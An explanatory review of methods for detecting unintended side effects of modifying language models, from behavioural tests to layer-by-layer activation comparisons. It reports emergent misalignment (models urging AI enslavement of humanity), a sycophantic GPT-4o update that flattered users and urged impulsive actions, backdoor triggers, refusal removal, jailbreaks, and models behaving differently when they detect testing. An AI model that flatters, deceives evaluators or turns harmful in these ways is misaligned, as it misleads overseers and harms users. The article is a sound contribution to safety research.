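# Detecting unintended side effects of model modification from a model's internals

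## What counts as a side effect of modifying a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually modify the network after its first training. They train it further on medical text or computer code, correct an outdated fact, try to remove dangerous knowledge, or push its internal computations in a chosen direction while it runs. The network is the *original model* before such a deliberate change and the *modified model* after it. A *side effect* is any resulting change in the model that the developers did not intend, whether harmful, beneficial or neutral.

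Developers usually look for side effects with behavioural tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They can also examine what the network computes between the two.

### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (an MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write as

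hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is what attention added and mₗ is what the MLP added. The vector hₗ is the token's *activation* at that layer. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for what comes next. For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a document of a thousand tokens produces about 131 million numbers, counting one activation per token per layer.

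Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) defines the activation after any layer as the starting vector plus everything added up to that point, and every later component takes that sum as its input. A disturbance at layer 10 therefore feeds into all later computation unless a later layer cancels it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes such cancellation in a small model, where attention heads remove what a first-layer head wrote. It also reports that activations grow exponentially in length from layer to layer in several models, so a difference of fixed size is a much smaller share of a late activation than of an early one.

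### What each kind of modification changes

Fine-tuning continues training a model on a new, usually much smaller set of examples. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce the error on those examples, may change every weight in the network. LoRA, a variant that needs less compute, freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. Both methods measure error only on the chosen examples, so nothing limits how the model's behavior changes on other inputs unless the developer adds a constraint.

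Knowledge editing changes selected weights directly so that a model states a different fact. GPT-2 XL, an early model from OpenAI, places the Space Needle in Seattle; Meng and colleagues edited it to answer Paris. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a store that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k\* stands for the Space Needle, and they search for a value v\* that makes the model answer Paris. The edit is then

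Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that the layer meets in ordinary text and Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one. This is the update that disturbs the other stored associations least, in the least-squares sense, while getting the new one exactly right. Least is not zero, though. It follows from the formula that the layer's output for any other key k shifts by Λ times the number k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, so subjects whose keys overlap with the Space Needle's shift along with it.

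Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge, for instance about weapons. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tries editing methods for the same purpose, and lists incomplete removal and damage to unrelated capabilities among its concerns. Unlearning may not actually remove the knowledge. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an ICLR Blogposts essay without experiments of its own, argues that forgetting in a network is closer to suppression than to deletion, because the network encodes each fact redundantly across many layers and one update rarely closes off every route to it.

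Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. In the notation of Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*,

h′ = h + α n̄ v

where v is a direction of length one, α sets the strength and n̄ adjusts for the different scale of activations at different layers. To find v, they averaged the activations on prompts that express a behaviour and subtracted the average on prompts that suppress it. *Ablation* is the subtractive cousin: it removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction, and adds nothing. A steered network counts as a modified model here, although it turns back into the original as soon as somebody switches the steering off.

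### Unintended changes and harmful ones

The Space Needle edit is an intended change, because Meng and colleagues wanted the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, and it did. Ong and colleagues found an unintended but fairly benign change when they steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, towards thoroughness. Its answers also disclosed more uncertainty, which many users would welcome.

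Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a harmful side effect in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 100 maths word problems, then gave it 520 harmful requests and had a second model grade the harmfulness of its replies from 1 to 5. The average grade rose from 1.24 to 3.42, though the training data had nothing to do with safety. They write that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness, but when they trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on the same problems with LoRA, its average grade went from 1.11 to 1.10.

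Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the developer intended, so the same change can be the goal of one project and a side effect of another. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from three models to see how easily the models would comply with harmful requests. The loss of refusals was intended, and the side effect was a fall of up to 26% on commonsense morality questions.

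Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square of the score changes on everything they were not steering. Squaring discards the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an accidental loss. That seems right for detection, because people can disagree about which side effects are damage. Steering models to hallucinate less, for example, also shifted their political views, by anything from 25% to the right to 28% to the left depending on the model. Similarly, someone who finds an unexpected difference inside a network can't judge whether it is harmful until it is clear what the difference does.

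### Why changing one thing changes others

Much of the explanation starts from the idea of a *feature*, a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable concept. If a model represents concepts this way, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present. A language model plausibly needs many more than 4,096 concepts. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold an enormous number that are *almost* at right angles.

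In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this room. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. It causes some interference between features, but this is tolerable when features are rare, because two rare features seldom appear together.

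The interference is easy to calculate. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which has length one. If someone pushes the activation 5 units along feature A's direction, and feature B's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with A's, the reading of B rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1, even though nobody meant to change B.

Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, later examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They found that the vectors for different tokens do overlap, and that the average squared overlap is roughly inversely proportional to the width of the activation. Their theory puts a typical overlap near one over the square root of the width, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. At that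 width, a push of 5 units would move an unrelated feature by only about 0.08, and a cosine of 0.2 would suggest that two features have something in common. These figures are a rough guide, because the measured vectors belong to tokens in the output layer, not concepts in the middle of the network.

Overlap is also a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and had a separate model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a reliable side effect, whereas steering in random directions did almost nothing. The cosine between two steering directions accounted for at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best alternative similarity measure for 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, while the side effects can differ.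 Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness raised its disclosure of uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it *less* thorough. Of the pairs with reliable effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine describes the immediate change in a reading at the steered layer, but the side effects apparently depend more on how the remaining layers process that change.

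Springer and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can damage safe behaviour even if the weight updates start out nearly at right angles to the few directions on which that behaviour depends, as one would expect of updates from maths problems. The updates can drift into those directions if the training objective curves towards them. Early in training, the damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this minimum by sixteen. Their experiments, on models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights, confirmed that the sensitive directions are few but did not measure the curvature, which is one of the theorem's conditions.

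*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) explains the same kind of failure differently. In its account, harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupts the late-layer step that turns this representation into a refusal. If this is right, checking only whether the model still represents a request as harmful could miss the problem.

### Tools for reading activations

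Because of superposition, each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation takes part in many features, so no single number identifies a concept. A *probe* is a simple classifier that gets around this by using the whole activation to detect a property the researcher names in advance. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses logistic regression, which multiplies the activation by learned weights and converts the result into a probability. A probe that works shows that the information is present at the layer being probed, but not that the model uses it.

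To look for changes that nobody has thought to name, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, so people must then work out what each feature represents. A crosscoder is a version that learns one dictionary shared by two models.

Steering and ablation are also tools for testing cause and effect. If adding a direction produces a behaviour and ablating that direction removes it, this is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction.

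Testing any of these methods requires cases with a known answer. One source is a *model organism*, a model that researchers have deliberately given a known property so that they can check whether a method finds it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, did something similar with prompts instead of training. They instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn, and their comparison method recovered the persona every time.

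### Weights, activations and outputs

The most direct way to compare two models is to subtract one's weights from the other's. This captures every change that training or editing made to the weights, but the billions of small differences are hard to interpret, and some have no effect. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a linear transformation to a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, which changes the weights but not what the model computes. Springer and colleagues condensed the weight change into an overlap score that emphasises the parts of the update where safe behaviour is most sensitive. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, with one clear exception. With LoRA, the relation did not hold. Comparing weights also cannot detect the side effects of steering, because steering leaves the weights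 unchanged.

To compare activations, researchers run both models on the same text and compare the vectors for the same token and layer. These vectors are comparable because a modified model starts from the original's weights and so largely keeps the same coordinates, which two separately trained models would not share. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) applies such a comparison to unlearning, harmless fine-tuning and emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples). The method does not need the fine-tuning data, but it can miss changes that the chosen text does not trigger. For example, a change that affects only Swedish questions about tax will probably stay hidden unless the text includes such a question.

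The same limit applies to outputs, which are what behavioural tests examine. Pope and colleagues compare two models' outputs without needing access to the network's internals. They give both models the same prompts, ask a language model to propose how the two sets of answers differ, and test each proposal on new answers without revealing which model wrote them.

Because a model computes its outputs from its activations, two models that give different next-token probabilities must differ in their activations or in the final step that converts an activation into scores. But their activations can also differ when both models produce the same words, either because a later layer cancels the difference or because the difference is too small on that prompt to change which token scores highest.

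## Why do behavioural tests miss side effects?

A side effect that harms users must eventually appear in the model's outputs, so a behavioural test could in principle find it. In practice, developers miss such effects for four main reasons. A fixed test contains only the questions its writers thought of. Rare behaviour may not appear in the limited number of prompts developers can run. A change can have no visible effect until a particular trigger appears or somebody trains the model further. Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

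### Questions that nobody asked

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write computer code with security holes. As intended, the modified model wrote such code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did, according to Nature Asia, the publisher's regional news site. They then asked the modified model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. It sometimes answered requests for philosophical reflections by saying that humanity should be enslaved to artificial intelligence, and some of its other answers contained harmful or violent advice. They found the same effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba Cloud. Nature Asia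 notes that it remained unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

If every question had a 20% chance of drawing a misaligned answer, ten questions would produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But a test can miss the problem if it asks the wrong questions. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions, so they could pass a standard refusal test. A coding test would find the insecure code, which the developers already knew about. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. Any average therefore depends on the questions chosen, and the 20% rate is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave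 in ordinary use.

OpenAI missed a side effect when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what would please them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first explained, in a statement that a forum post reproduces as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

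OpenAI had tested the update on datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and had run safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff talked with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The dataset results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of checks, and no deployment test measured it, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, began withdrawing the update the next day, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

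More prompts of the same kind would probably not have helped, because sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to see it within two days of release. The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching it, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had rewarded the model for getting good ratings. The people who simply talked to the model did notice something, so OpenAI had behavioural evidence of a problem but gave it too little weight. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask whether model diffing could have caught the problem before release. They answer "maybe", and their experiments used a small Google model, not GPT-4o.

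### Comparing free-form answers

The method of Pope and colleagues does not require guessing the side effect in advance. They sort a bank of prompts into groups. Their Persona bank has 135 groups of 1,000 statements, and each group covers one trait or attitude, such as agreeableness or interest in science. They ask both models whether they would say a given statement, and each model writes a free answer of up to 112 tokens. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how the answers differ in content.

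Another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then tests the hypothesis on prompts that GPT-5 was not given. It receives the hypothesis and one prompt with its answer, is not told which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the text fits the original model. Pope and colleagues collect 120 to 400 such ratings per hypothesis and compute the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the modified one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the hypothesis does not help tell the models apart, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. A hypothesis counts as validated if its AUC is significantly above 0.5 after correcting for the number of hypotheses in the batch. The cost is about nine cents per hypothesis.

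They applied this to three modifications: reasoning distillation, which trained Llama-3.1-8B on a large amount of reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1; ten successive ROME edits to Llama-3-8B; and an attempt to make Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter. Besides the Persona statements, they used sentence openings from Wikipedia (BOLD) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

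| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits were supposed to change ten facts and nothing else. One made the model answer that Abel Seyler, a theatre director, was living in Tirana when he died, and another concerned the year the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service. The edits worked, raising accuracy on the ten questions from 36% to 98%. Pope and colleagues also ran the Persona statements as a fixed test, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next token. Across the 135 groups, these scores changed by an average of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who saw only those scores would have concluded that the edits had not changed the model's attitudes.

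The free-form answers had changed a good deal. When the prompt was the opening of a sentence about a film or television actor, the modified model often described the actor as an exile, a political prisoner or the victim of an assassination, frequently with a link to the USSR or Albania. The hypothesis that it does this had an AUC of 0.88. Pope and colleagues connect the drift to the edited facts, since Tirana is the capital of Albania. That can only be part of the explanation, because Belarus also came up repeatedly and none of the ten edits mentions it. The modified model also tended to answer statements about personality with rating scales and diagnostic labels, where the original had answered conversationally. A yes/no score can't detect these changes, because two answers can begin with the same word and then differ completely.

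GPT-5's summary of the validated hypotheses also lists a greater willingness to justify harm or deception. For instance, the modified model more readily treated lies and broken promises as acceptable means to a good end. This would be the most worrying of the three side effects, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The hypothesis about lies and broken promises had an AUC of 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The statistical test also applies only to the individual hypotheses, each of which may combine several differences, and not to GPT-5's summary of them.

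The counts also depend on the judge. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the average number of validated editing hypotheses across the three banks fell from 29 to 14. With GPT-5-nano, it fell to 17. In a separate run on the Persona statements, with Gemini as the judge and the other settings at their defaults, only 9 of 135 passed. The figure of 41 of 135 is therefore specific to one judge, but the modifications ranked in the same order under all three, so the drift after editing looks real.

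For the unlearned model, the comparison validated none of the 135 Persona hypotheses. This suggests that the method does not simply invent differences between any two models, though it doesn't prove that these two had none. With 400 ratings per hypothesis, a single real difference among them would have needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass. The fixed yes/no test showed a shift of 0.089 on statements about utilitarianism, which the free-form comparison did not confirm. Pope and colleagues regard that as the correct outcome, but the shift could also be a small real change that the free-form comparison missed.

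On BOLD, about 10 of 50 hypotheses for the same model were validated. The model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong about people and institutions, and none of the hypotheses mentions Harry Potter. A developer who had used only the Persona bank would have seen no side effects. But the BOLD effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59, and it nearly disappeared under the other two judges.

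In the editing experiment, a fixed benchmark missed changes that another behavioural test found. Pope and colleagues used only prompts and answers, so the flat persona scores are a reason to read what the model writes, not to look inside it. To show that it adds anything, an internal method has to be compared with a test that reads the model's answers, because beating a yes/no questionnaire is not enough.

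### Behaviour too rare to sample

Pope and colleagues examine typical answers and acknowledge that they may miss rare failures. The size of this problem is easy to calculate. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of all prompts, a random sample of n prompts will show the behaviour at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a side effect appears on 1 in 10,000 prompts. The probability of seeing it in a test of 1,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so a developer would miss it about nine times out of ten. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the probability of missing it in n prompts, 0.9999ⁿ, has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 30,000 prompts. In general, the number of prompts needed is about 3 divided by the side effect's rate. Conversely, after 1,000 prompts without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service that handles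 ten million prompts a day would produce the 1-in-10,000 behaviour about a thousand times a day.

Seeing a behaviour once in the modified model doesn't establish that it is a side effect, because the original model may occasionally do the same thing. Suppose the original misbehaves on 1 prompt in 10,000 and the modified model on 2. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a developer would need roughly 235,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone also has to grade the answers. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, running 30,000 prompts on the original model will yield about 30 false alarms and three genuine cases.

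All of this assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will ask. If the model misbehaves only on a topic that the test set leaves out, running more prompts from that set will never reveal the problem. Testers can do better than random sampling by searching deliberately for bad answers, provided they have some idea where to search. Dumas and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may add harmful behaviour at rates too low to detect normally, and ask whether amplifying the difference between two models could make it visible. They propose this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

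### Triggers and recognisable tests

Some behaviour is rare because it depends on a trigger. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase or other cue appears in the prompt. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work by Chua and colleagues (2025), who used backdoor fine-tuning to induce emergent misalignment in reasoning models. Random prompts are very unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since a trigger of eight random letters, for example, has about 209 billion possibilities. A developer is unlikely to create a backdoor like that by accident, so it matters mainly when someone else has influenced the training data.

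A model could also recognise that it is being tested, and behave well during the test but differently afterwards. Test prompts often look different from ordinary ones. They may describe an improbable situation or repeat a public benchmark that was part of the model's training data. More prompts of the same kind would not help, since the failures are not being missed by chance. Comparisons between models also become harder to interpret, because a modification that only made the model better at spotting tests would look like an improvement in its behaviour. Prompts taken from real use reduce the problem as long as the model can't tell that they are part of a test.

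### Models that somebody will update

Further training can bring out behaviour that did not appear before. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that, after fine-tuning on related but different text, models recovered information they had supposedly unlearned. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no test of inputs and outputs, even with unlimited queries, can certify that a model will still behave well after its next update.

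One formal account defines alignment and robustness using a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an output the model must not give for that input. A model is aligned if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to a given set of update data if it still produces none after one step of gradient descent on those data, whatever the size of the step. An aligned model may not be robust, because two models can compute the same function with different weights and then respond differently to training.

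Two models can behave identically and still respond differently to the same training. A toy model with two weights, whose output is w₂w₁x, shows how. The output is x for every input if both weights are 1, and also if w₂ is 10 and w₁ is 0.1, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two versions. Suppose we train each version for one step towards the answer 2 for the input 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. In the first version, both weights move to 1.01 and the output becomes about 1.02x. In the second, w₂ hardly moves but w₁ doubles to 0.2, so the output becomes about 2x.

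The proof takes two successive linear layers, W₂W₁, and replaces them with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁), where A is any invertible matrix. A cancels out, so the function stays the same. After one training step, A no longer cancels, and Bakman and colleagues show that for any target output, some choice of A makes that step move the model's output for a forbidden input to the target. The number of forbidden outputs that a single step can produce grows in proportion to the width of the layer.

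The theorem is proved for a simpler network that approximates the language model. The update trains only this network's last two linear layers, for one step on squared error, although Bakman and colleagues say that the argument extends to other losses. The model must make some error on the update data, and certain vectors computed from the update data and the forbidden input must be neither parallel nor perpendicular. These technical conditions seem mild. The result is limited in practice because it shows only that, for a well-behaved model, there exists a dangerous one with identical outputs. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary fine-tuning would produce the dangerous model.

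To find out whether real language models can have this property, Bakman and colleagues trained for good behaviour at the current weights and bad behaviour after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Before the step, their version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe replies to 95% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, close to the ordinary model's 98%. After the step, its safe-reply rate fell to 9%, while the ordinary model's was 97%. In a separate test on facts the model was supposed to have forgotten, its score went from 0 to 1. The bad behaviour mostly carried over to updates on other general instructions, with a safe-reply rate of 22% on AdvBench after a step on examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset. A step on maths problems had little effect, leaving the rate at 92%.

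Bakman and colleagues think milder forms of this fragility may be common in standard training, but they do not claim that the extreme form is. They also concede that their trained models, unlike the twins in the proof, do not match the ordinary ones exactly, so a broad enough behavioural test might expose them. They reply that one could make the model pass any fixed benchmark by adding it to the training objective. This is a good reply if the worry is an adversary who knows the benchmark, but it has less force for accidental side effects, where nobody is training the model to pass.

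A developer who controls every update can get around the theorem by testing again after each one. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues list behaviour after the update among the things that certification could examine, along with the weights and the update rule. The result matters more for open models, which other people will fine-tune on data the developer never sees. Methods that read activations can also miss the difference between the two models in the proof, whose activations are identical everywhere except between the two altered matrices.

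## What does a layer-by-layer profile of activations show?

The simplest way to look for side effects inside a model is to run the same text through the original and the modified model, record the activations at every layer, and calculate how far apart they are. This gives one number per layer, and together the numbers form a *layer profile*, which shows where the two models start to differ and whether the difference grows or shrinks in later layers. In the earlier example of a thousand-token document and a 32-layer model, a profile reduces 131 million numbers from each model to 32. This discards nearly all the information about the change, and which information remains depends on how the distance is measured.

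### Comparing activations one at a time

The most direct measure is the length of the difference relative to the length of the original activation:

dₗ = ‖h′ₗ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations for the same token after layer l. A value of 0.1 means the modification moved the activation by a tenth of its length. Dividing by that length corrects for activations growing from layer to layer. The measure doesn't depend on the direction of the movement, so a shift towards deception and an equally large shift towards longer answers give the same value.

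Cosine similarity compares only directions:

cₗ = hₗ · h′ₗ / (‖hₗ‖ ‖h′ₗ‖)

The cosine similarity of two activations is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so it is still 1 if a modification only doubles an activation. It also drops very little for small changes in direction, and is still 0.995 after a modification shifts an activation at right angles by a tenth of its length.

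### Comparing whole sets of activations

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange a whole set of inputs. Take the original model's activations for N inputs at one layer as the rows of a matrix X, and the modified model's as the rows of Y, and subtract the average from each column. In the form that *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses,

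CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can get the same number by listing how similar each pair of inputs is in each model and taking the cosine between the two lists. A CKA of 1 means that the arrangements match, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Both models must receive the same inputs, but *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that their activations can differ in width.

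Adding a constant vector to all the activations, multiplying them all by the same number or rotating them doesn't change CKA, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). This is useful for comparing separately trained networks, but a modified model largely keeps its original's coordinates, so a rotation or an offset between the two is a real change that CKA misses. For example, if steering adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, CKA removes that vector completely by subtracting the average activation, so CKA at that layer is exactly 1 however strong the steering is.

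CKA can also stay high when a modification erases something. Suppose that the activations at a layer vary along just two directions, with 99% of the variance along one and 1% along the other, and that the modification erases the second direction entirely. XᵀX then has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal, while XᵀY and YᵀY have 0.99 and 0, so

CKA = 0.99² / (√(0.99² + 0.01²) × 0.99) ≈ 0.99995

Anyone reading this score would conclude that nothing had happened, even though the model could have lost all its refusals if they depended on the erased direction. CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance counts for about a ten-thousandth. The relative size of the difference in activations would be much harder to overlook, at about 0.1 in this example,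 assuming that the activations average zero.

A low CKA isn't conclusive either. Adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers the score, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating features or rescaling them unequally can also lower it. Using too few inputs inflates the score. For two sets of random vectors, CKA is about D/(D + N), where D is the number of dimensions and N is the number of inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated sets would score about 0.80. The inflation is smaller for real activations because they are concentrated in far fewer directions. The survey also lists an unbiased variant of CKA.

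### Shifts and probes

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, take the first two such directions of the original model at each layer, c₁ and c₂, and measure how far the average activation h̄ₗ has moved along them:

sₗ = √[(c₁ · (h̄′ₗ − h̄ₗ))² + (c₂ · (h̄′ₗ − h̄ₗ))²]

The mean PCA distance is the average of sₗ over all layers. It measures the offset that CKA discards, but only in two directions out of thousands, and opposite movements on different inputs cancel out. It is also not scaled to the length of the activations, so its values are hard to compare between models. A companion measure, PCA similarity, is the cosine between the two models' first principal components.

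All these measures are general. A probe tests for one chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful. The developer trains a probe gₗ on the original model's activations, applies it unchanged to the modified model, and records its accuracy on inputs xᵢ with known labels yᵢ:

accuracyₗ = (number of inputs where gₗ(h′ₗ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / N

If a probe trained on the original model is less accurate on the modified one, the modified model may have lost the information or may represent it along a different direction. Training a second probe on the modified model helps distinguish the two, since the new probe can succeed only if the information is still there. A probe measures only the property it was trained on. It can also remain accurate when the model's behaviour fails, as in the lost refusals that *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes.

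The *logit lens* applies the model's own final step, which normally converts the last activation into token scores, to the activations of earlier layers, and needs no training. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used it on four small and medium-sized models before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task rose mainly in the later layers, and they concluded that early layers contain little information about the task. But the lens can only detect information that is already in the form of an output. In a 32-billion-weight model, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that next-token accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose to over 60% on one benchmark. Those 50 layers presumably do something useful, so a flat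 logit-lens profile there is weak evidence that a modification did not change them.

### Suppressed and destroyed knowledge

Xu and colleagues used layer profiles to study whether unlearning destroys knowledge or only suppresses it. Their main models were Yi-6B, trained to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B, trained to forget mathematics problems. They compared six unlearning methods and later added four more. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the text it should forget. Some models received one unlearning request and others up to 100 in succession. Xu and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model, on the forgotten text or on a similar amount of other text, to see whether its accuracy recovered.

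After a single request, forgetting was mild and easy to reverse, and CKA and PCA similarity stayed close to 1 at every layer. A long series of requests did much more damage. The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 requests, carried out with gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The original model scored 78.9% on the text to be forgotten and 73.1% on CommonsenseQA, a general multiple-choice test.

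| Learning rate | Accuracy on forgotten text | CommonsenseQA | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy on forgotten text after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 69.5% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 19.6% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 19.3% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

The models in the last two rows do about equally badly on behavioural tests. Both score about what guessing among five answers would give on CommonsenseQA, and neither solved any of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Yet relearning fully restored one and did almost nothing for the other. The PCA distance already differed between them before relearning. Over four runs, its 95% confidence interval was 1.7 to 21.4 for the recoverable model and 60.3 to 206.1 for the other. CKA showed a similar difference. Under the harshest setting, it fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there after relearning, while under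 milder settings it recovered.

Membership inference, which researchers often use to check that unlearning worked, gave misleading scores. It uses a model's output probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data. The score fell from 70.8% in the original model to 26.1% in the ruined one. After relearning, it rose to 74.5%, above the original, even though accuracy on the text was only 2.1%.

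Stronger behavioural tests did no better. At a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on the forgotten text was zero. Xu and colleagues tried to restore it with paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), five worked examples in the prompt, and compression of the weights to four bits, but none of these raised it above 0.03%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten text raised it to 67%.

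Fine-tuning on a full-sized set of unrelated text also brought accuracy back to 66%. Because that text did not contain the answers, this is better evidence that the knowledge had survived than the earlier fine-tuning, which could have taught the model the material again. Some of the improvement may still come from the return of general language ability, which unlearning had also badly damaged.

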